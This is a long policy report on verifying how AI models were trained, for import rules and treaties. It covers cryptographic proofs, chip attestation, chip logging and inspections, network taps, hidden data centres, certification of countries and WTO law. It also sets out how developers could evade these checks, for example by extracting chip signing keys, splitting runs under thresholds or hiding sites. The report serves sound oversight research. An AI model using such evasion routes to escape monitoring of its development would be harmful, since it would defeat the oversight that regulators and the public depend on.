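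The scheme saves work by proving only a sample of the results. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the network cables gives the auditor an independent record. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct. This resembles replay, except that the auditor receives a proof and never sees the data, the weights or the procedure.

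The protocol has three types of proof:

- The developer makes a genesis proof at the start. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full step on them as described.
- In-training step proofs cover the steps that the auditor chooses to challenge, during the run or afterwards.
- For an ex-ante attestation, the developer commits in advance to a claim about the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step proof then includes a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

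The ex-ante attestation comes closer than any other proposal in this literature to a ready-made condition for letting a model cross a border. A developer could commit to using fewer than 10^25 training operations, and an importing authority could check the proofs without learning the model's design.

Like replay, sampling can miss small errors. The auditor would check 4,605 numbers in each challenged set of results. The chance of missing every error would be about 10^-20 if 1% of the numbers were wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% were. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also give a formula for finding undeclared data by checking which examples the developer used. If a developer secretly trained on 10% more data than it declared, 49 random checks would have a 99% chance of revealing it. By the same formula, a 95% chance of finding a billion undeclared tokens in Llama's 15.6 trillion would require about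 47,000 checks.

For a run costing $100 million, they estimate that a realistic set of challenges would cost about $326,000, including full proofs of only ten of the 100,000 steps. Their calculation assumes batches of 2,048 tokens, but spreading Llama's training tokens over 100,000 steps gives 156 million per step, so proving a whole step could cost much more.

Most of the overhead during training comes from making the results exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this at 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s. Gensyn's exact replay of OPEN-1B made training about five times slower, but Gensyn wanted identical results on quite different machines. This proposal needs them only on the same type of chip. The eight-H100 test left out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across several chips. When tensor parallelism was used,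 the repeatable settings they tested cut the speed of an important kind of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this.

They list thirteen open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking rounded matrix multiplication; a cheaper proof of each multiply-and-add; a proof of the backward pass of a full language model in a chip's own arithmetic |
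| Repeatable training | A repeatable attention calculation with under 5% overhead; exact descriptions of how different chips round |
| Hardware witnesses | An open-design network device fast enough for a frontier cluster; a way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a witness for traffic inside each server; a test that separates chip errors from cheating |
| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training spread over several sites |
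| Tools | A converter from ordinary training code to the committed description |

They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. Kaizen already proves the backward pass, but for a small image model and in whole-number arithmetic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in a training run the size of Llama's. Even one such error looks just like a deliberate change, so honest developers could be wrongly suspected of tampering.

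The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it could not have verified DeepSeek-V3 or Solar Open. An authority that adopted it in 2029 might be able to use it on only a few of the models seeking entry.

### What a secure chip signs

Hardware attestation avoids almost all of this cost, because a chip can sign a statement about a computation much faster than anyone can prove it mathematically. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes how this works for training. In outline:

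1. The chip hashes the training program when it loads.
2. The program hashes the data, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished weights.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes with a secret key.
4. The verifier checks that signature, then checks the manufacturer's certificate, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The verifier still needs to know what the training program does, since the first hash only identifies it. A chip would also sign the results of a program designed to deceive the verifier.

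Asokan worked on two systems of this kind. Laminator used Intel processors to attest the training of small classifiers, and the attestation added at most 0.32% to the running time. Its successor, PAL\*M, combines a newer Intel technology with an Nvidia H100 and works with language models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

PAL\*M handles datasets too large to fit in protected memory. If the program hashed the files on disk first and read them later, the developer could swap them in between. PAL\*M therefore adds each record to a running hash as the program reads it, and the final hash doesn't depend on the order of the records. This added 5.66% to training time and about 1% to fine-tuning time. Attesting facts about a dataset, such as the distribution of an attribute, added as much as 70%, but the developer has to do that only once per dataset.

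AICert, the demonstration by Aguirre and Millet, uses a chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As the server starts, the module records hashes of the firmware, important system files, and the program that loads the operating system, so changing any of them would change the record. Aguirre and Millet do not report how much this slowed the fine-tuning. Their version required the training data to be publicly available online, so a developer with confidential data could not have used it.

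All of these tests were far smaller than a frontier run, which would need statements from thousands of chips and some assurance about the traffic between them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Nvidia's current protection cannot hash the traffic between chips in a server fast enough.

Researchers have also published physical attacks on secure hardware, in which someone with access to the machine extracts its secrets or interferes with its operation. This is a serious weakness in a border test, because the developer may own the building and have unsupervised access to the chips for months. A developer that extracted a signing key could attach a valid signature to a record of a training run that never happened. An authority could reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from data centres under independent guard, but it would then have to trust the guards.

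### Trusting the chip maker

Intel and Nvidia are American companies. If the EU or India required attestations for an American model, the certificate at the end of the chain would come from a company under the exporting state's jurisdiction. The American government might press the manufacturer to certify a false key or keep quiet about a flaw, and the importing state would have trouble finding out. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese model whose training Huawei's chips had attested.

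China has objected to possible tracking in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. A border scheme that relied on Nvidia's signature would meet similar suspicion, even if the chip reported only hashes.

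One answer is to use open chip designs. Each government could study the plans, then cut open a random sample of finished chips to confirm that the factory had followed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect even ordinary custom verification chips to take six to ten years. They think open designs would take longer, because states would have to agree on them.

The inspected part could be simpler than an AI processor. In the 2026 proposal, the auditor installs its own device on the network, so neither side has to trust a signature from the other's chip maker. Avoiding that trust is a good reason to keep working on the zero-knowledge approach, even though attestation takes much less computation. Between allies, who already buy each other's processors for banks and armies, a manufacturer's certificate may be enough.

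### Whether the data was lawful, complete and correctly labelled

Like replay, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can show which files a program processed, but not whether the developer had permission to use them or labelled them correctly.

Mithril Security tells developers on its *AICert* page that they can "Prove absence of copyrighted data for training". The certificate contains only a hash, so someone with the data would still have to read it and decide who owned the copyright.

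Asokan suggests adding certificates from outside bodies for facts that no computation can establish. A publishers' association, for instance, might certify that it had licensed the dataset with a particular hash. The border authority could then check that this hash matches the one in the attestation, and would need to trust the association only about the licence.

Software can do part of the checking for content rules. An ex-ante attestation can include a claim that a public classifier flags no more than a set share of the data. China's 98% software test could work this way. An official would choose the sample, and the developer would prove the result without handing over any documents.

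It is harder to prove that the training record is complete. If the committed starting weights were another company's model, the developer could report every later step honestly and still hide the model's origin. The developer could rule this out by also proving that it generated those weights from a random seed. But neither a proof nor a replay of one training run can show that there were no other runs.

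## Monitoring chips and data centres

A verifier has to monitor the hardware to find training runs that a developer has left out of its records. Researchers have worked out several ways to do this, mostly for treaties between rival states.

The verifier must check that the developer used its declared computing as stated, and must also look for computing that nobody declared. For declared computing, it can ask for records and access to machines. If it finds no undeclared computing, it may have looked in the wrong places.

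### Chips that log fragments of the model

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that covers both tasks. It works like this:

1. An international body records every advanced chip as it leaves the factory and keeps a directory of who owns it.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly stops work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
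3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, and gives the verifier hashes of it.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights. The two sides test it by replaying parts on computers they both trust, then check whether the run broke any rule.

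A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds only a fragment of the weights. But a fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, and inventing a false training history that ended in exactly those numbers would probably be very hard. Copies of the weights are taken at random times because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could load innocuous weights just before it.

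Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. The developer's physical access to the chips is a weakness here too, so inspectors would have to detect any damage afterwards. The firmware also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the system could not verify what they were used for.

### How many chips to inspect

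Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to detect it. Suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains past it. Performing another 9.9 × 10^24 operations within a year would take at least 314 chips running at full speed. A chip picked at random would have about a 0.3% chance of being one of them and holding a log from the run. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

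| Limit on a training run | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures are for runs that reach at least twice the limit. A log from before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training before reaching it. A run that went only slightly over would leave very few later logs to find.

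Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10^25 operations would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

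### Can anyone still count the chips?

The directory depends on advanced chips coming from a few known factories. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories as of 2023 could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size used for efficient AI training. He expected governments to notice a new factory by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes the supply chain as narrow enough to monitor.

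There are probably still few factories, but a directory is complete only if every country that makes the chips takes part. A directory kept by the United States and its allies would miss Chinese-made chips unless China let monitors into its factories.

Chips that have already been sold are a bigger problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were in use, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Shavit's figure of 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, no longer seems high. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips, and anyone starting a directory now would have to trace the owners of millions of them.

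### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's work into four questions: whether the developer's declaration is true, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known data centres ran any large undeclared jobs, and whether any hidden data centres exist. A developer that wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so a scheme is only about as good as its weakest check. Small violations can also add up, for instance if a developer does part of a forbidden run in a known data centre and the rest in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each limit at half the overall limit.

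They propose six layers of monitoring. Each could in principle answer all four questions, so that one layer can fail without the scheme collapsing.

| Layer | What it examines | State of readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of the code and data on each chip | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
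| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signals | Methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | States already do this for other agreements |

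Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced chips with some of the security features in the top row. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic, but the pilot tested a finished model, not its training. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

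A verifier can attach analog sensors to existing chips and use the readings for compute accounting, but a small job can still go undetected within the margin of error. Narrowing that margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The layers of verification that depend on people need no new technology. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and a secret shared by that many people is hard to keep. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a data centre is being used for.

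Baker and colleagues think the technical layers could be evaded until they receive substantial research and investment. Scher and Thiergart also expect most mechanisms to need years of research, but they believe inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG guard processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That looks optimistic compared with the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for custom verification chips.

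All six layers are meant for activity on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues say that it would be feasible to verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but it might not be feasible to verify one covering 100%, because a developer could break it with very little computing. A ban on pirated books would have to cover 100% of the data.

### Taps on the cables

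*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted in August 2026, develops the network tap into a full design for two states that do not trust each other's chips. Taps on the cables into each group of servers hash all the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and the developer keeps the traffic.

Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the same site. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one of these computers. Each computer repeats the recorded computation, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The draft's goal is a system built from existing parts that could be installed within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

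The paper argues that checking only total training FLOP is not enough, because the total reveals little about whether a developer followed other rules. For example, it cannot show whether a model is on an approved list or is being used for fraud. This is right for a treaty with such rules, but a border authority might only want to enforce a compute ceiling. Even then, it would have to know which jobs belonged to the model before adding up their FLOP, so it would need much of the same detailed evidence.

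One reader of the draft argued that exact replay is much harder for training than for inference (running a finished model), because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the system prevents an exact match. Another objection was that developers will move their serious work elsewhere if monitored hardware is slow and awkward to use. The author replied that inference is usually repeatable already, and suggested starting there and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. A border rule that depends on how a model was trained would have to wait for those methods.

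The practical tests in the draft each cover a single component. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether simple optical splitters can tap the fastest links in an AI data centre, and has begun experiments on wiping chips' memory so that a hidden job cannot remain there. The author has exactly reproduced the inference of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that tries to distinguish training from inference using readings such as power use and temperature. These demonstrations are useful, but they do not show that the whole system would work against a state trying to defeat it.

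### Looking for hidden data centres

The taps can monitor only the data centres that a verifier knows about. The draft acknowledges that hidden data centres would defeat the scheme, but leaves that problem to others.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten detection methods by whose agreement they need. Inspections need the consent of the suspected state, and automatic reporting by chips depends on rules for hardware makers. The other methods can work without the suspected state's help, which makes them more useful to an importing country.

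Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. But images can't show what the chips are computing, and a determined state could put the data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of plant that uses a lot of energy.

Electricity records let a verifier estimate the most computing a site could have done. This works best for the largest sites. At half of peak speed, about 640 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a year. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 450 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few hundred American homes. Cooling and other equipment would add to that, but the site would still be unlikely to stand out in satellite images or a power company's records.

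Chip records may therefore be more useful than searches for buildings. If a country imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres can hold, the rest must be elsewhere. Customs data can reveal the surplus, and banks can flag unusual purchases. These records miss chips made domestically and chips bought before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can now train one model across many small sites.

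People can explain what the other evidence means. An engineer or a building contractor may know that a site exists, who uses it and what for. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Since a government could stop its citizens from contacting a foreign verifier, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, which would again need the government's consent.

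### A ceiling needs more evidence than a minimum

A country might admit a model only if its developer used at least 10^24 operations to train it, perhaps to make sure that a supplier did the work it was paid for. The developer can choose a training run and give the verifier its records to check. Undeclared computing could only raise the total, so the verifier can ignore every other site.

A ceiling of 10^25 operations is much harder to verify, because training at one data centre the verifier doesn't know about could put the model over the limit. The verifier therefore needs evidence about every site the developer could have used, including rented ones in other countries.

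A full training record would narrow the search if replay confirmed it, because the verifier could follow the weights from their random starting values to the finished model. But for some computing, the record would show only the data it produced. For example, a developer could generate synthetic text at an undeclared site, and the European Commission would count that computing towards the model's training total if the text was not public. The verifier would still have to know about the other sites to rule this out.

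An importing state could rarely get this evidence alone. To check an American developer that also rented chips in Norway, India would need cooperation from the developer, the cloud company, and probably the American and Norwegian governments. The exporting state can inspect sites at home more easily, but it has the same difficulty abroad. The American rule on overseas data centres would not help, because it does not cover what customers train.

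An importing state would probably have to settle for a signed list of sites, supported by cloud bills, with penalties for leaving anything out. The list would only be the developer's own declaration, but customs records and whistleblowers would give the developer some reason to fear being caught if it were incomplete.

### Ways around a compute total

Even a verifier with good access would find that a compute total is becoming harder to measure and less informative.

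Developers can spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a rule that exempted small data centres could miss such runs. They suggest limiting the connections between groups. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only enough outside bandwidth for a chatbot's text. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that joint training requires with other groups.

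A developer can also spread training over time. Using fewer chips for longer makes a run less visible from outside, but it barely helps against Shavit's random inspections, because inspectors get more chances to pick each chip. Reporting one long run as several short ones might work better. Five runs of 8 × 10^24 operations, each starting where the last one stopped, would all be under the EU's threshold, even though the final model took 4 × 10^25. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known method. An authority that wanted to allow ordinary fine-tuning would instead have to add up the compute from all earlier runs, as the Commission does.

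Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and use, because the model writes its own training examples. Suppose it writes 16 attempts of equal length at a problem and the developer trains only on the best. With N active parameters, each token position in the answer takes:

- 16 × 2N = 32N operations to generate the attempts
- 6N operations to train on the best one

About 84% of the computation is then inference. A verifier that sorted jobs by power use or network traffic could easily mistake this inference for customers using a chatbot. Shavit's logs would not distinguish the two either, because the weights do not change while a model is writing, and a logged fragment would look the same whoever had asked the question. The verifier would have to find out which answers went back into training. Scher and Thiergart's limit on connections would also be less effective, since the attempts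 are only text, though a slow link would delay the delivery of updated weights to the chips that generate them.

Better algorithms weaken the measure even if everyone reports honestly. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years a model trained with 10^25 operations would be as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^25 today. To keep out the same capabilities, the authority would have to lower its ceiling to about 1.25 × 10^24 operations. A developer could perform that many in a year with only 80 H100s.

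Lowering the ceiling would also make monitoring more expensive. In Shavit's table, cutting the limit from 9.9 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^23 raises the number of inspections a year for 100,000 chips from 771 to 13,300. If the limit kept falling, inspectors would eventually be checking universities and small companies. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed compute limit is likely to hold indefinitely. They recommend that monitoring instead follow the most capable models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

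## A proposal to admit only AI from certified countries

An importing state that cannot monitor foreign data centres could rely on the governments that have authority over them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn a certificate by regulating its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. The scheme would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

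### What the organisation would do

The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators. It would then audit whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. It would help countries that fell short, and it might keep a register of AI chips and their owners. It could not punish anyone itself, so enforcement would depend on the members' own trade laws.

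As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country require three kinds of licence:

- **Models** trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations. Before training, the developer would tell its regulator about the data, the training procedure and the hardware. The developer or an outside body would assess the risks, and the regulator would be able to check that the training ran on the declared hardware.
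- **Companies** that train with more than a set amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules before.
- **Data centres** with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would account for its chip purchases, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The suggested threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's, and by the 6ND formula it would cover DeepSeek-V3 and both Solar Open models. The threshold for data centres looks too high to match it. At half of peak speed, 999 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about eight months. The developer would need a licence for that run, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to ask to see it.

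The United States, the EU and China would all probably have to change their laws to earn a certificate under this standard. The EU requires notice of large training runs but not permission for them, China checks services before launch, and the American rule covered exports of finished weights.

### The aviation, shipping and money-laundering models

Three existing bodies already audit governments in this way.

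| Body | What it audits | What can happen to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civilian Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How the country oversees its aviation industry | Other countries ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How the country applies shipping standards | Foreign ports detain its ships or turn them away |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Its laws against money laundering, and whether they work | The FATF puts it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

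ICAO cannot ban an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can keep airlines from countries that don't out of the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet ICAO's minimum.

Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a good part of the decline. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

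An authority admitting foreign AI models would depend on the home regulator more than a port does. A port inspector who doubts a foreign regulator can go aboard and look at the ship, whereas the AI authority can test the model's behaviour but learn little from the weights about how it was trained.

### Why a country would join

A country with AI companies would join the organisation to keep its export markets and its supply of chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, cites a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Under the proposal, a few major countries could start the organisation and use trade bans to bring in the rest.

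In the basic version, each member decides whether to adopt the bans. A stronger version would require countries to adopt them in order to be certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer that another did it. If the bans were already law in every member country, a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. But the stronger version would be harder to launch, and if one or two large markets left, the others might drop the requirement too.

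### What the importer no longer sees

The proposal calls the home regulator a "firewall". The regulator inspects the developer, and the international auditors inspect the regulator, so training data, code and weights need not leave the country. This would make it much easier to choose where to replay a training record. An American regulator, for example, could repeat segments in the developer's own data centre, without a neutral site or an export licence.

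The scheme would also help when developers train on chips rented abroad. If an American developer trained a model partly in Norway, and Norway was certified, the Norwegian operator would have to check the developer's licence and report the run to its own government, so India would not need to negotiate with anyone in Norway.

In exchange, the importer gives up asking its own questions. If the agreed standard doesn't cover pirated books, the certificate won't either. The home regulator also has no better technical methods than a foreign one, so it would probably still miss a small forbidden dataset. Its advantage is its legal power to search offices, question staff and prosecute people who lie.

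Setting the standards could still expose some secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, the organisation needs to know how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute. A country whose developer had found a method ten times as efficient might not want to reveal it. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks. They expect such measures to reduce the problem but not solve it.

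### One model, from training to sale

Suppose South Korea, Norway, Germany and Canada all hold certificates, and a Korean company plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations.

1. The company, which already has a developer's licence, tells the Korean regulator what data, methods and chips it will use.
2. It rents the chips in Norway. The operator there confirms the licence and reports the run.
3. The Korean regulator checks that the training took place on those chips. An outside body tests the model for dangerous abilities.
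4. The regulator approves the model, with conditions on how the company protects the weights and who may fine-tune them.
5. A German company builds the model into software for hospitals and offers it in Canada. It declares which model the software contains and where the training took place.
6. Canada confirms that the countries involved hold certificates, and admits the software.

Canada has learned almost nothing about the training run. If auditors later found that the Korean regulator had been approving projects without reading them, the organisation could withdraw South Korea's certificate. Canada would then have to refuse the German software and every other product containing a Korean model, even if the model's developer had followed all the rules. A warning list like the FATF's would be a gentler first step.

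### Would a regulator be strict with its own companies?

A government that has spent billions on a national AI industry has an obvious reason to regulate it leniently. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common failures of certification, both of which a lenient regulator could cause: nobody does in practice what the certificate stands for, or the programme misses its stated goals.

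Trager and colleagues propose that the auditors examine results as well as laws, as the FATF does. Importing countries could also make their own assessments, as the US does through the FAA. Members could also choose to trade only with countries that let the organisation monitor companies directly. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said that a notice that the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

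These replies conflict with the promise to protect secrets. Auditors can count a regulator's staff, read its procedures and see how often it has refused a licence. To judge whether the regulator was right to approve a particular training run, they would need the developer's records, which the firewall is meant to keep in the home country. The scheme can therefore probably expose a regulator that does no work, but it would probably miss an exception that a hard-working regulator made for a favoured company.

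### AI hidden inside other products

Members would require "any AI involved in product development" to come from a certified country. Read literally, this requirement covers a car whose engineers used a coding assistant and a toaster whose maker used a chatbot to translate the manual. No customs officer could check compliance, and most manufacturers could not say whether all the AI involved came from certified countries.

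Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. They mention chain-of-custody audits, in which every company that handles a product documents where it came from. The Forest Stewardship Council uses these for timber, because a plank looks the same whether or not it came from a well-managed forest. They also point to techniques for marking digital files. A mark would help honest sellers, but a startup that had renamed Kimi K3 would leave the mark out.

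A narrower rule would be more practical. Members could apply it only to models and to products whose main function depends on one. They could also rely on sellers' declarations, backed by penalties. This rule would still do little about published weights.

### Countries outside the scheme

Uncertified countries could trade models and chips among themselves. How much this mattered would depend on which countries remained uncertified. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU about 5%. A group of certified countries led by the United States and the EU would start with about 80%. If the United States and China both stayed out, the certified countries could have at most 10%.

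Chip supply gives members some further leverage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so Taiwan's participation would be very important. Trager and colleagues also recommend the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, under which a buyer refused by one member cannot buy from another. China could still make its own chips. If it stayed out, the market would probably split into two with different rules, and members would have no influence over training in the other market.

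Poorer countries that cannot afford a regulator could be shut out. The organisation would offer to monitor companies for them directly, leaving their governments to impose any penalties, and would help them build their own agencies. There is a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where ICAO's 2016 audit found a serious safety problem. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country fixed the problem.

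This is a good answer for a country that wants to export AI. Most poorer countries mainly want to use it, and for them the import ban may be the larger burden. If China had no certificate, a member would have to give up cheap Chinese open models and, on a strict reading, anything built on them, including Singapore's SEA-LION. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation, or a separate one, share safe AI technology and its benefits, but the sharing would have to be generous to make up for the loss of those models.

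### Related proposals in late 2026

No government has adopted the scheme, but several newer initiatives include parts of it. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It asks companies for testing before release, and asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

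Twenty-two leaders signed the call at first. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on, and wants governments to enforce existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Canada has proposed a separate Technology Stability Board, according to Uuk. That proposal fits the prediction in Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that several overlapping institutions would emerge rather than one.

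*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

After the September summit between the United States and China, the American government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Just before the summit, the Korea Times had argued that such talks should lead to verification to guard against covert AI development.

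American companies have made voluntary promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord under which an external auditor would assess their internal controls. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose the auditor. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that the accord lists only what each company "should" do.

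In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose the condition closest to a border rule. They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits.

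| Proposal | Would it examine training runs? | Would it make trade conditional? |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Undecided: it does not define "verification" | No |
| US–China dialogue | Not as announced | Not as announced |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly, if companies give them access to training records | No |
| White House accord | Only as far as a company's internal controls cover training | No |
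| Martin and Kelly's model | Probably, since it covers development | Its summary mentions no trade condition |
| LaForge and Orr's market condition | Not necessarily: it centres on tests before release | Yes |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board's reporting system | Yes, through notice before training | Only for access to computing power |

LaForge and Orr's plan would suit a group without the United States or China, because it relies on the size of the members' markets, not their share of the world's chips. The members could pool their testing facilities and examine each model themselves, so a lenient regulator abroad would matter less. They would still have to rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model, unless their audits also covered training records.

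## What trade law allows

A country that refuses AI models because of how their developers trained them may break its trade agreements. The most widely shared of these are the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include nearly every large economy. The WTO does not seem to have ruled on an AI model yet. The closest precedents concern shrimp and seal products, and they give countries more freedom to restrict imports than one might expect.

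### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services. For goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) bans most restrictions on imports and exports, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) limits mandatory product standards. For services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser because many duties apply only to sectors a country has promised to open. A condition on training could therefore break the rules for goods but be lawful for services.

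*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the classification of generative AI as unresolved. The same question arose earlier for digital products. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that a WTO work programme meant to settle it was still under negotiation after 25 years.

Devices are the easy case because a phone, car or toy with a model inside is a good. A rule about the model's training is therefore a condition on selling the device.

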